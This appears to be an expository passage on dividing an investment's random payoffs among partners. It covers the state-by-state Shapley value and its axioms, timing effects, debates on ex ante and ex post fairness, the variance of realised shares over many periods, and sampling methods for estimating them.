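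The newspaper shops are in a better position. Dror and colleagues assume that every shop observes its own demand, whoever it orders with, and that everyone can work out what any group of shops would have ordered. If a group would have ordered 40 copies and its customers wanted 46, it would have been 6 short. Its cost for that period is the shortage multiplied by the lost profit per copy. Over many periods, the average of these costs approaches the group's cost in the expected game, as long as the distribution of demand does not change. The method assumes that a shop's demand is the same whether it orders alone or with others. Shops must also know how many customers they turned away, which a till does not record.

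For the investment, the equivalent method is to subtract 60 from A's revenue in the accounts. This gives OA's payoff if O and A would have built the same asset without B and A would have sold as much. B might dispute the second assumption, arguing that B's customers also buy from A and that A would have earned 10 less per period without them. In that case v(OA) is 0 on average, and the Shapley value gives each partner 26.67. B's claim is worth 6.67, but the accounts would be the same whether it was true or false.

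The partners can also disagree about timing. Suppose A earns 20 in both periods, so there is 40 to divide. If O and A would have built in ignorance, their payoff as a pair is −20, and the Shapley value of the game in this state gives them 10 each and B 20. But with hindsight, O and A may be tempted to argue that the warning signs were obvious and that they would never have built on their own. Nobody can test this claim. If it is accepted, their payoff as a pair becomes 0, and each of the three partners gets 13.33. B then loses 6.67 in this state, which has a probability of 1/4, and this loss accounts for the entire fall in B's expected share from 20 to 18.33.

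Whoever does the calculation may also have a stake in the result. In the model of Sakr and colleagues, the infrastructure provider works out in advance what every coalition would install. The provider probably knows the costs best, but its own share depends on the result. Sakr and colleagues assume transparency, although they cite research in which established firms overstate the cost of building a network to keep competitors out.

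It is sensible for the partners to agree on the model before anyone knows the state. The contract could set OA's payoff at A's audited revenue minus 60 in every state, and treat O and A as having built. O and A might really have done something else, but this rule uses only figures that all three partners can check. The partners would still have to argue about B's effect on A's sales, but only once, and before they knew how much money A would make.

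### Other ways to represent the uncertainty

Listing every state requires a lot of information. If the investment ran for ten periods instead of two, there would be 1,024 states, and if B's revenue could also take two levels in each period, there would be more than a million. In practice the partners would use a formula to calculate payoffs from revenues instead of writing out the table. Grabisch and Lorenzini compare several representations that require less information.

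| Representation | What the parties need to know | The pair OA in the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each coalition | Lowest and highest payoff | Between −20 and 60 |
| Separate distribution for each coalition | Possible payoffs and their probabilities | −20, 20 or 60, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 |
| States with shared probabilities | Every coalition's payoff in every state, and agreed probabilities | The OA column of the table of states |
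| States with differing beliefs | Every coalition's payoff in every state, and each party's own view of how likely the states are | The same column, but no agreed mean |

Intervals suit parties who can name a best and a worst case but have no basis for probabilities. *Cooperation under interval uncertainty* (Alparslan-Gok, Miquel and Tijs, 2009) extended the theory of two-person games to interval payoffs. With intervals alone, however, the partners cannot calculate a mean or tell how the payoffs of different coalitions vary together. For example, OA gets between −20 and 60 and OAB gets between 40 and 120. B's contribution to OA is always 60, but the partners can conclude from the intervals only that it lies between −20 and 140.

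Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot began the study of random coalition payoffs in the 1970s. They gave each coalition its own payoff distribution and used these distributions to promise payments first and correct them later. Separate distributions are easier to estimate than a full list of states, but, as noted above, they do not show which payoffs occur together. Charnes and Granot also required payoffs to be nonnegative, which rules out OA's loss of 20. Jeroen Suijs and co-authors later let each coalition choose among several random payoffs and let the players differ in their attitudes to risk.

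Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham used states with shared probabilities and added a description of which states each player can tell apart. This helps with timing, because the parties must write down who would have known what. For example, A might know after the first period whether business was good, while O might have to wait for the annual accounts.

Agreeing on probabilities can also be hard. Suppose O thinks that A has an even chance of a good period, while A puts the chance at 3/4. By A's estimate, its average revenue is 100 over the two periods, v(OA) is 40 and v(OAB) is 100, so O and A can each expect 40. O expects to receive only 30. They agree only on B's expected share, which is 20 under both estimates.

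Grabisch and Lorenzini's own model allows for such differences and for parties who cannot put a probability on everything. Suppose O is sure that A's total revenue has at least a 1/4 chance of being 120 and at least a 1/4 chance of being 40, but has no idea how the remaining probability of 1/2 is divided among 120, 80 and 40. The model assigns all of that remaining probability to the lowest value, 40, so O values A's revenue at 30 + 10 + 20 = 60 instead of 80. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe this attitude as risk-loving. That seems to be a slip, since it is cautious to assume the worst about what one does not know.

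Parties with different beliefs have no single expected game, so they cannot agree on one set of expected shares. They can still sign a contract that specifies what each receives in every state, because those payments do not depend on how likely anyone thought the state was.

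## Which fairness properties survive when payoffs are random

The partners can write infinitely many different contracts that name a payment for every state, so they need a test of which payments are fair. Shapley's axioms single out one division when each coalition's payoff is fixed. Every payoff is fixed within a state, so the partners can apply Shapley's rule to each state separately. The resulting shares make up the state-by-state Shapley value.

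Let X be A's total revenue over both periods, which is 120, 80 or 40. OA then earns X − 60 and OB earns 0. All three partners together earn X, because B's revenue exactly pays for the building. O and A split X − 60 equally, and all three split the remaining 60:

$$\varphi_O=\varphi_A=\frac{X-60}{2}+20=\frac{X}{2}-10,\qquad \varphi_B=20$$

| A's total revenue X | Probability | O | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
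| 120 | 1/4 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 120 |
| 80 | 1/2 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 1/4 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Mean | | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

Although O sells nothing, its share rises and falls exactly as A's does, because A could not earn any of its revenue without the site.

### Axioms for random payoffs

Chau and colleagues restated Shapley's axioms for payoffs of this kind. Their own interest was in explaining the predictions of statistical models. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoffs are random because the model is uncertain about its predictions. They kept to the original list of three axioms:

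- Symmetry: if the players swap names, their shares swap with them.
- Efficiency: if only the members of some group T affect what any coalition earns, the shares of T's members add up to T's payoff. (This also covers null players.)
- Linearity: the shares in the sum of two random games are the sums of the shares in each.

The wording of the axioms has hardly changed since 1953, but each axiom is now an equality between random variables, so its two sides must be equal in every state that can occur, not just have the same distribution. For example, A's revenues in the first and second periods have the same distribution but differ in half of the states.

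Chau and colleagues proved that only the state-by-state Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. The proof needs more than Shapley's theorem, which covers the game in each state separately. It must also rule out payout rules that let B's payment in a bad state depend on what the coalitions would have earned in a good one, as insurance contracts do, because none of the axioms explicitly forbids such rules.

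The proof starts with unanimity games, as Shapley's 1953 proof did. In these games, a coalition earns an amount C if it contains every member of some group T, and nothing otherwise. Here C is random. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to C both within T and within T plus any one outside player, so the outsider gets 0 in every state. Swapping two members of T doesn't change the game, so their shares are equal in every state. Each member of T therefore receives C/|T|, whatever C might have been in other states.

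Every random game is a sum of unanimity games. The random amount that belongs to group T is

$$C_T(\omega)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v_\omega(R)$$

which is what T earns beyond the amounts that belong to the smaller groups inside it. Linearity then determines all the shares:

$$\varphi_i(v_\omega)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{C_T(\omega)}{|T|}$$

Collecting the terms for each coalition turns this into the usual average of marginal contributions, calculated in state ω. In the investment, the amount for OA is X − 60, the amount for OAB is X − (X − 60) = 60, and all the others are 0. An amount can be negative, as it is for OA when X is 40. O and A then each lose 10 from that amount and receive 20 from the 60, so each ends up with 10.

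### Calculating the shares before or after the state is known

The means in the table match the expected shares, and they would do so in any random game. Write w(S) for the weight of coalition S in Shapley's formula. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi_i(v_\omega)]=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w(S)\,\mathbb{E}\left[v_\omega(S\cup\{i\})-v_\omega(S)\right]$$

$$=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w(S)\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]=\varphi_i(v)$$

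The first line holds because the weights are the same in every state, and the second holds because v(S) is defined as the mean of S's payoff.

Under the Shapley value, the partners therefore cannot gain on average by changing when the shares are calculated, but under other rules they can. In the expected game of the investment, the nucleolus gives each partner 26.67. If the partners wait until the state is known and then apply the nucleolus, B gets 30 when X is 120, 26.67 when it is 80 and 13.33 when it is 40, for a mean of 24.17. B would therefore want to settle in advance, while O and A would want to wait.

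Hougaard and Moulin (2018), in *Sharing the cost of risky projects*, call the property that prevents such quarrels Independence of Timing. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob finance two risky projects that cost 1 each. Ann benefits if at least one succeeds, and Bob only if both do. Suppose that each project has a 0.2 chance of success, independently of the other, and that Ann and Bob divide the cost in proportion to their chances of benefiting. Those chances are 0.36 and 0.04, so Ann pays 1.80 of the total cost of 2. If they instead apply the rule after the results are known, Ann pays everything when she alone benefits, and they pay equally when both benefit or neither does, so she pays 1.32 on average. Proportional division therefore violates Independence of Timing, and Bob saves 0.48 on average if he can get Ann to settle early.

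Independence of Timing is an argument against proportional rules and the nucleolus, but it does not single out the Shapley value. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) cites Robert Weber's theorem on rules that average marginal contributions over joining orders, where some orders may be likelier than others. These are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom and never give anyone a negative share when larger coalitions earn at least as much as smaller ones. If O and A always joined before B, in either order with equal chance, the expected shares would be 10, 10 and 60, and calculating the shares state by state would give the same means. Adding the symmetry axiom leaves only the Shapley value, which treats all joining orders as equally likely.

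The exchange also depends on having every coalition's payoff in every state. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which play moves from one position to the next and coalitions can threaten each other. A coalition's strength is the lead it can guarantee over everybody else. One method calculates this lead over the whole future. Another goes position by position and takes each player's later share as given. The two methods always agree for two players, but the paper gives a three-player game in which they differ. They can differ because, with three players, a coalition's later strength need not equal its members' later shares minus everybody else's. The partners in the investment avoid this problem as long as they calculate each coalition's payoff for the whole investment before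 dividing anything.

### In every state or only on average

Partners who agree on expected shares of 30, 30 and 20 could promise each other those amounts. The promises are efficient on average because they add up to the expected total of 80. But they match the actual total only half the time, leaving 40 undivided when X is 120 and falling 40 short when X is 40. No fixed payments can do better, because the total varies.

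The contract therefore has to make somebody's payment vary. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe a form of contract, due to Suijs and colleagues, in which player i receives

$$d_i+r_i\left(v_\omega(N)-\mathbb{E}[v_\omega(N)]\right)$$

The fixed parts d add up to the mean total and the fractions r of the surprise add up to 1, so every such contract is efficient in every state. In the investment, the state-by-state value has fixed parts of 30, 30 and 20, and fractions of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

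B has no part in the surprise because of the null player axiom and linearity, even though splitting it three ways would be just as efficient. Subtracting the expected game from the random game leaves a game of surprises, in which OA and the coalition of all three partners are each worth X − 80 and every other coalition is worth 0. B adds nothing to any coalition in any state of this game, so B is a null player and gets nothing. O and A are interchangeable, so they get half each. By linearity, the partners can then add these amounts to their expected shares. Making B bear some of the risk requires giving up the null player axiom or linearity, or else arguing that B's presence affects how A's revenue varies.

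A player can also be null on average without being null in any state. Suppose a fourth partner, C, adds 10 or subtracts 10, with equal chance, whichever coalition C joins. C's average contribution is 0, so C's expected share is 0. The state-by-state value gives C the whole gain or loss. A fixed payment of 0 would leave it with the other three, even though only C caused it. If the gain or loss arose only on O's site, the state-by-state value would assign half of it to O.

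Symmetry weakens in a similar way. If B earns 40 per period instead of 30, A and B each bring in 80 on average, but B's amount is constant while A's varies. They are interchangeable in the expected game, and both have an expected share of 30. However, B gets 30 in every state, while A gets 50, 30 or 10 depending on the state. This is consistent with the symmetry axiom, because A and B are interchangeable only in the states where A earns exactly what B earns. By contrast, O and A in the original investment are interchangeable in every state and always get equal shares.

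Now suppose that B's revenue is as volatile as A's and independent of it. When A earns 120 in total and B earns 40, A gets 50 and B gets 10. When the revenues are swapped, so are the shares. The firms' revenues have the same distribution, not just the same mean, yet the firms receive different amounts whenever their revenues differ. About the most they can ask for in advance is that their shares have the same distribution.

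Linearity holds both in every state and on average, but some natural-looking contracts break it. B's expected share is a quarter of the mean total, so the partners might give B a quarter of whatever they earn, which is 30, 20 or 10. This contract is efficient in every state, but it isn't linear. The investment is the sum of two games, one that pays X − 60 to O and A and one that pays 60 to all three partners. If the partners settle each game separately by the same method, B gets nothing from the first and 20 from the second, for a total of 20 in every state instead of 30, 20 or 10.

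Timmer, Borm and Tijs (2000), in *On Three Shapley-Like Solutions for Cooperative Games with Random Payoffs*, allow only percentage contracts. They start from three formulas that give the same answer in an ordinary game and adapt each to random payoffs. The three versions still agree if all players rank random payoffs by their means, but they can differ when players have different attitudes to risk.

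The Shapley value is linear across games, but it is not always additive across price lists, because adding two price lists does not always add the corresponding games. In Hougaard and Moulin's model, a coalition's stand-alone cost is the cost of the cheapest set of projects that would serve all its members. Suppose either of two projects would serve Ann, and each of two price lists makes a different project free and charges 1 for the other. Ann's stand-alone cost is 0 under each list, but it is 1 when the lists are added, because both projects then cost 1. Partners who divide the costs of foundations and equipment separately could have the same problem if some coalitions would have chosen a different design.

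Young's monotonicity condition holds in each state and for the averages, but it does not guarantee that a partner who becomes more productive on average will be better off in the state that occurs. Suppose A takes on riskier customers and earns 70 or 15 per period instead of 60 or 20. A's average contributions rise, and its expected share rises from 30 to 32.50. But in the state where both periods are bad, A's contributions are lower than before, and its share falls from 10 to 5.

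### Fair prospects or fair outcomes

The partners could also give each other the right expected shares by drawing one of the six joining orders at random and paying each partner what they add in that order. If X is 80, B would receive 60 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 20, and the payments would always total 80. It is hard to call this lottery unfair if fairness requires only that everyone's expected share be right, though most people would think it a strange way to run a business.

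Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1960s, starting from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Segal explains in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, the theorem assumes that each individual ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society prefers one prospect to another if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

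Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example now usually told with a kidney. Two patients need it equally and would benefit equally. Harsanyi's equally weighted sum is the same whether the doctor gives the kidney to the first patient or tosses a coin, because one patient gets it either way. Diamond thought the coin was clearly better, since it gives the second patient a "fair shake".

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, point out that the objection applies to any view, utilitarian or not, on which two prospects are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. If it does not matter which patient gets the kidney, tossing a coin and giving it directly to one patient have equally good outcomes however the coin lands. A theory that judges each outcome without regard to the chances that led to it therefore cannot prefer the coin toss.

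*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces the replies to Diamond's objection. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that society should follow the same standards of rational choice as anybody else, but as Amartya Sen noted, this assumes what Diamond had questioned. Harsanyi also made a more interesting argument. He said that the patients did not choose who they are, so each has already been through a "great lottery of life" in which they might have been the other person. On this view, their chances were equal before that lottery, and a coin toss adds nothing. Simon Grant and co-authors replied that people may reasonably judge a lottery over who they are differently from a lottery over what they get. It would be odd to tell the second patient that a chance of being somebody else makes up for having no chance of the kidney.

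John Broome answers by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over, so the coin toss and the direct gift do not have equally good outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but they note that someone still has to specify how to redescribe the outcomes and show that this leads to no contradiction. They propose counting chances among the things people value. A half chance of a kidney could then be worth more than half as much as a kidney, and a planner who cared about that would toss the coin.

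The best case for judging fairness by outcomes rather than prospects comes from an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico that Mongin and Pivato discuss. Under one policy, the first person has a welfare level of 3 and the second has 1, for certain. Under another, a coin toss gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Each person's expected welfare is then 2, so anyone who wants equal prospects should choose the coin toss. But it is certain to leave the two people 4 apart instead of 2. Adler and Sanchirico conclude that policymakers should care about how equal outcomes are likely to be rather than how equal people's prospects are.

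Those who judge fairness by prospects can answer with a case in which favoring more equal outcomes goes against everyone's wishes. One policy gives two people welfare levels of 9 and 81, and a coin decides who gets which. Another gives them 25 and 64 in the same way. Each person expects 45 under the first policy and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. A planner who adds up the square roots of welfare, a standard way to give extra weight to the worse off, scores the first policy at 3 + 9 = 12 and the second at 5 + 8 = 13, whichever way the coin lands. The planner would therefore choose the second policy, even though both people prefer the first.

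Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that a deal is fair when people agree for incompatible reasons. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a deal gives one person 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, and gives the other person the reverse. Each believes that their own good state has a probability of 0.6, so each expects 8, and they both accept only because they disagree about the facts. O and A could likewise agree on a contract because they had different views of A's business, and their agreement would then be little evidence that the contract was fair.

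Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, connected the dispute to timing. Roughly, a rule is linear if it does not matter whether society judges before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Myerson proved that a linear rule that never chooses an option worse for everyone must be utilitarian. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) later showed that, for two people, these rules are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

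The Shapley value is also linear, so the same restriction applies to it, but the restriction rules out no division of v(N) when players can transfer money and each unit is worth the same to everyone. Every division then has the same total, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to another. The Shapley value selects one division based on what each coalition could have earned, which Myerson's rules do not use.

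The conflict is also less severe for money than for the kidney, because money can be divided. An equal chance at the kidney may be the fairest thing the doctor can offer, but the state-by-state value gives the partners the right expected shares and also satisfies the axioms in each state. Someone who cares only about prospects would accept it, along with many other contracts, including the lottery over joining orders. Someone who cares about outcomes would reject that lottery because it pays B either 60 or nothing for the same contribution. The second view seems better for a partnership that can avoid the lottery without giving anything up.

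However, caring about outcomes does not settle who should bear bad luck. Leroux and Fleurbaey (2019) argue in *Ex post costs and ex ante decisions* that when people decide under uncertainty, the result is only partly their doing, so a fair division of the realised cost or gain must use what they knew when they decided. The state-by-state value uses only what the coalitions would have earned in the state that occurred. If A's revenue comes to 40, O and A get 10 each and B gets 20, whether the cause was a recession that nobody foresaw or A's decision to take on customers it knew to be unreliable.

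## How far realised shares depart from expected shares over several periods

O can expect 30 from the two-period investment, but if A has two bad periods, O receives 10. The difference between the realised share and the expected share, here −20, is O's gap. For player i in state ω it is

$$g_i(\omega)=\varphi_i(v_\omega)-\varphi_i(v)$$

The realised share here is the Shapley value computed separately for each state. Each player's gap, the realised share minus the expected share, is 0 on average. In every state, the gaps add up to the difference between the actual total and its mean, which other payout rules would divide differently. The players need the variance of a gap to know how large it is likely to be.

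### The variance of a share

Shapley's formula multiplies the payoff of each coalition by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. For player i, the coefficient of coalition S is

$$a_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!} & \text{if } i\in S\\[2ex]-\dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} & \text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

The variance of a weighted sum depends on how its terms vary together, so

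$$\mathrm{Var}[\varphi_i(v_\omega)]=\sum_{S}\sum_{S'}a_i(S)\,a_i(S')\,\mathrm{Cov}[v_\omega(S),v_\omega(S')]$$

Chau and colleagues give the same result in terms of marginal contributions, with four covariances for each pair of coalitions.

In the two-period investment, only OA and OAB have random payoffs, and their variances and covariance are all 800. O's coefficients are 1/6 for OA and 1/3 for OAB, which gives a variance of (1/36 + 1/9 + 2/18) × 800 = 200. A has the same coefficients and therefore the same variance. B's coefficients are −1/3 and 1/3, so the variance and covariance terms cancel and B's variance is 0. O and A each have a standard deviation of 14.1, nearly half of their expected share.

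### Why a game of variances gives a different answer

Applying the Shapley value to the variances of the coalitions' payoffs does not give the variances of the partners' shares. In this calculation, OA and OAB would each have a value of 800, so O and A would each be assigned 400 and B would be assigned 0. These numbers add up to the variance of the total, but they are twice the variances of the actual shares. O's and A's shares rise and fall together, so the variance of the total also includes twice their covariance.

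In this case the shortcut at least gives the right proportions. Now suppose that B earns less when A earns more, so that B earns 10 in a period when A earns 60, and 50 when A earns 20. The three partners then together earn 70 in every period.

| | O | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the share | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Shapley value of the game of variances | 267 | −133 | −133 |

O receives half of each firm's revenue, so its share is 30 in every state, while A's and B's shares still vary. In the game of variances, O looks like the source of all the risk because coalitions without O have no risk. A and B get negative numbers because each offsets the other's fluctuations.

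Such a game is useful for measuring how much each player adds to the variance of the total. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, studied it for a portfolio, where a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' random returns. They proved that each asset's Shapley value is the covariance of its return with the return of the whole portfolio. In one of their examples, the second of two assets always moves twice as far as the first, in the opposite direction. The returns have variances of 1 and 4, but the Shapley values are −1 and 2. The negative value means that the first asset reduces the total risk, which matters to an investor deciding what to hold. But a partner who wants to know how uncertain its own income is needs the variance of its share.

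### Who carries the risk

The double sum over coalitions does not make it easy to see where a player's risk comes from. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, use a clearer form. It builds on the amounts C_T from the proof for random payoffs, which the members of each group T split equally, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[\varphi_i(v_\omega)]=\sum_{T\ni i}\sum_{T'\ni i}\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C_T,C_{T'})}{|T|\,|T'|}$$

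A player's risk therefore comes only from groups the player belongs to. In the original investment, only OA's amount is random, so O and A each bear half of every surprise in A's revenue and B bears none, even though all three shares depend on the same asset.

B is exposed to every risk except chance changes in A's revenue, and O is exposed to all of them, even though it has no customers. If the building cost came in 12 above the estimate, then under the cost shares worked out earlier O would pay 8 of the extra, and A and B 2 each. This assumes that O and either firm would have built as a pair and faced the same overrun. If the asset stood idle for one average period, the partners would lose 40 of A's revenue and 30 of B's. O would bear 35 of that loss, A 20 and B 15.

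### From two periods to many

Suppose the asset runs for T periods instead of two, at the same building cost. Write X for A's total revenue over all T periods, which averages 40T. B earns 30T. OA's own amount is X − 60, OB's is 30T − 60, and a further 60 belongs to all three, because they pay for one building instead of two. The shares are

$$\varphi_O=\frac{X}{2}+15T-40,\qquad \varphi_A=\frac{X}{2}-10,\qquad \varphi_B=15T-10$$

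and the expected shares are 35T − 40 for O, 20T − 10 for A and 15T − 10 for B. With T = 2 these are the familiar 30, 30 and 20.

O's gap is half the difference between X and its expected value. A's revenue in each period is 20 above or below its mean, so O's share is 10 above or below its mean. If the periods are independent, their variances of 100 add to 100T over T periods, and the standard deviation of O's gap is 10√T. If A's revenues are perfectly correlated across periods, so that they are all high or all low, the standard deviation is 10T.

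| Periods | O's expected share | Standard deviation, independent periods | Standard deviation, perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 14.1 (47%) | 20 (67%) |
| 5 | 135 | 22.4 (17%) | 50 (37%) |
| 10 | 310 | 31.6 (10%) | 100 (32%) |
| 20 | 660 | 44.7 (7%) | 200 (30%) |
| 40 | 1,360 | 63.2 (5%) | 400 (29%) |

The gap in money between realised and expected shares typically grows with the number of periods, even when the periods are independent, but it grows more slowly than the expected share. Over ten periods, O's expected share is 310. If the periods are independent, O receives between 270 and 350 with a probability of 89 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated, O receives either 210 or 410.

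A's gap is the same as O's in money, but A's expected share over ten periods is only 190. The standard deviation of this gap is therefore 17 per cent of A's expected share if the periods are independent and 53 per cent if they are perfectly correlated.

### What averages out

Most businesses lie somewhere between the two columns, and for them how long the correlation lasts matters more than how strong it is. Suppose A repeats the previous period's result with probability 3/4. The correlation is then 0.5 between neighbouring periods, 0.25 between periods two apart, and soon close to zero. In a second case, any two periods have a correlation of 0.2, however far apart they are, perhaps because A chose its location once and cannot change it. After ten periods the standard deviation of O's share is similar in the two cases, at 51 and 53. After forty periods it is 108 in the first case and 188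 in the second, or 8 and 14 per cent of the expected share. Over more periods the percentage keeps falling towards zero in the first case, but never falls below about 13 per cent in the second.

Mistakes in the forecast do not average out either. If A's true chance of a good period is 0.4 instead of 0.5, O receives 2 less per period than the partners calculated. This shortfall grows in proportion to T, while the effect of independent luck grows only with √T. Even so, the shortfall takes about 25 periods to reach 50, one standard deviation of O's total share over that time, so the partners could not tell a bad forecast from bad luck for most of a typical asset's life.

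Published comparisons of forecast Shapley shares with the shares partners later realised seem to be rare. The closest is a simulation by Sakr and colleagues of their edge computing model. It uses the nucleolus to divide the payoff, so the sizes of the gaps between forecast and realised shares do not apply to the Shapley value, but the effect of correlation does.

In one version of the model, demand in each hour varies independently by up to 100 per cent of its expected level. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the standard deviation of a provider's total revenue over five years is only about 0.3 per cent of the mean, because the variations largely cancel out over 43,800 hours.

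In the other version, high or low demand tends to persist, as it does in real internet traffic. Sakr and colleagues simulated 100 demand paths for an owner and two providers, and at the highest level of uncertainty both providers lost money on some paths. Lengthening the investment from five years to ten raised everybody's typical payoff but also widened the spread. A longer investment does better mainly because demand has more time to grow. Good and bad years cancelling out probably contributes little, because at the highest level of uncertainty the model's average demand and the typical deviation from it grow at the same rate, so the spread of total revenue stays roughly constant as a percentage of the mean.

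### Discounting and the upfront cost

If each period's money is worth 90 per cent of the previous period's, O's expected share over ten periods is 188, compared with 310 without discounting. The standard deviation also falls, to 21.5 with independent periods and 65.1 with perfect correlation. But it rises as a percentage of the expected share, from 10 to 11 per cent with independent periods and from 32 to 35 per cent with perfect correlation.

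The percentages are higher partly because discounting shrinks the revenues but not the building cost, which the partners pay at the start. When periods are independent, discounting also raises the percentages by giving early periods more weight, so later ones offset them less and averaging can reduce the gap only so far. If the asset lasted forever, O's expected discounted share would be 310 and its standard deviation 22.9, about 7 per cent of the expected share. Without discounting, that percentage would fall towards zero as the number of periods grew.

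A known upfront cost doesn't change the standard deviation of a partner's share, but it lowers the expected share, so the standard deviation becomes a larger percentage of it. Over two periods, O's expected share of the revenue is 70, and the standard deviation is 14.1, or 20 per cent of that. Subtracting O's 40 of the cost leaves 30, and the same standard deviation is 47 per cent of that. Over ten periods the cost matters much less, as the standard deviation is 9 per cent of O's expected share before the cost is subtracted and 10 per cent after.

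An uncertain cost adds to the spread of realised shares only once. If the building cost has a standard deviation of 12 and is independent of A's revenue, it adds 64 to the variance of O's share, however many periods there are. The standard deviation of O's share rises from 14.1 to 16.2 with two periods, and from 31.6 to 32.6 with ten.

### Estimating the gap from simulated revenues

In practice, revenues are rarely simple enough for these formulas. Partners are more likely to have a model that generates possible revenue paths, each covering the whole life of the asset. For each path, they can calculate what every coalition would have earned and, from that, the Shapley value. The average of these values over many paths estimates the expected shares, and their spread estimates the variance.

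In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) prove that both estimates are unbiased if the Shapley value on each path is exact and the sum of squared deviations from the average is divided by the number of paths minus one. Their players are data suppliers, such as hospitals that provide a random batch of patient records for each round of training a statistical model. Each set of batches produces a different game, just as each revenue path does. For the ten-period investment with independent periods, 1,000 paths give a standard error of 1.0 for O's expected share and about 0.7 for the share's standard deviation, which is 31.6.

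The partners have to use the same simulated path for every coalition. If they simulated OA and OAB separately, the average shares would still be right, but B's share would appear to have a standard deviation of 29.8 even though it never varies.

### One joining order for each path

Three partners can work through all six joining orders on every path. With twenty or more players that takes too long, and it is quicker to draw one joining order at random for each path and record what each player adds. Let M be the amount player i adds. For any given path, the average of M over joining orders is the Shapley value on that path, as *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) notes for this kind of sampling. Averaging over paths as well gives the expected share, so the sample mean of M is an unbiased estimate of that share.

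The spread of M is another matter. By the usual decomposition of a variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(M)=\mathrm{Var}_\omega[\varphi_i(v_\omega)]+\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\mathrm{Var}_R(M\mid\omega)\right]$$

where R is the joining order. The first term is the variance of the realised share. The second is the variation between joining orders on the same path, which has nothing to do with the partners' luck. For the ten-period investment with independent periods, the two terms are as follows.

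| | Variance of the realised share | Variation between orders | Variance of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1,000 | 70,300 | 71,300 |
| A | 1,000 | 37,500 | 38,500 |
| B | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The standard deviation of O's share is 31.6. Using the spread of M instead would give 267. The same mistake would give B a standard deviation of 141, although B's share is exactly 140 on every path.

Averaging over K independent orders on each path divides the second term by K. Even with 100 orders per path, O's apparent variance is still 1,703, so the standard deviation is 41 instead of 31.6. A better method is to draw two independent orders for each path and calculate the covariance of the two contributions across paths. The two contributions have only the path in common, so their covariance equals the variance of the realised share, and for B it is correctly 0.

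Kargin (2005), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, studies the variation between joining orders in its own right. In one three-player example, every player has a Shapley value of 20, but the variances across joining orders are 299, 230 and 155. Kargin has bargaining in mind, where a player's payoff may depend on the order in which players negotiate. The variation is a risk for players who bargain that way, but not for players under a contract that pays everyone the average over orders.

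Kargin also applies the measure to a study of heart disease, in which the Shapley value attributes 21 percentage points of the incidence rate to smoking, and uses the variation between orders to test whether this figure is statistically significant. That seems to be a mistake, because the variation comes from the way smoking interacts with cholesterol and would be just as large if the researchers had data on everyone in the world.

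### How accurate the sampling methods are

Jia and Pei tested the effect of simulating more games (paths) and using more orders per game, with ten players and two data sets, one artificial and one on the quality of white wine. With 100 orders per game, increasing the number of games from 10 to 200 cut the variance of the estimated mean by about 94 per cent in both data sets. Increasing the number of orders per game from 100 to 1,000 cut that variance by 40 to 90 per cent and the variance of the estimated variance by 70 to 99 per cent. Partners who only want expected shares should therefore use most of their computing time to simulate more games. Those who also want to know how far realised shares depart from expected shares need many orders per game too, or a correction for having too few.

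It also helps to sample orders in pairs whose errors tend to go in opposite directions, as in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (Illés and Kerényi, 2019). In seven of the paper's eight test games the variance was no higher than with independent samples, and in five the estimates improved by almost 60 per cent on average. One simple pair is an order and its reverse. In the ten-period investment, B adds 300 if it joins last, 240 if it joins right after O alone, and otherwise nothing. The pair's average is therefore either 150 or 120, close to the true 140. The variance of this average is 200, compared with 10,000 for the average of two independent orders.

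Stratified sampling estimates a player's average contribution separately for each position in the order and then combines the estimates, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes. This removes the chance variation in how often the player comes first or last. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) shows that stratified sampling has a smaller error bound than simple random sampling once the number of samples exceeds (n + 1)²/4, which is about 110 for twenty players.

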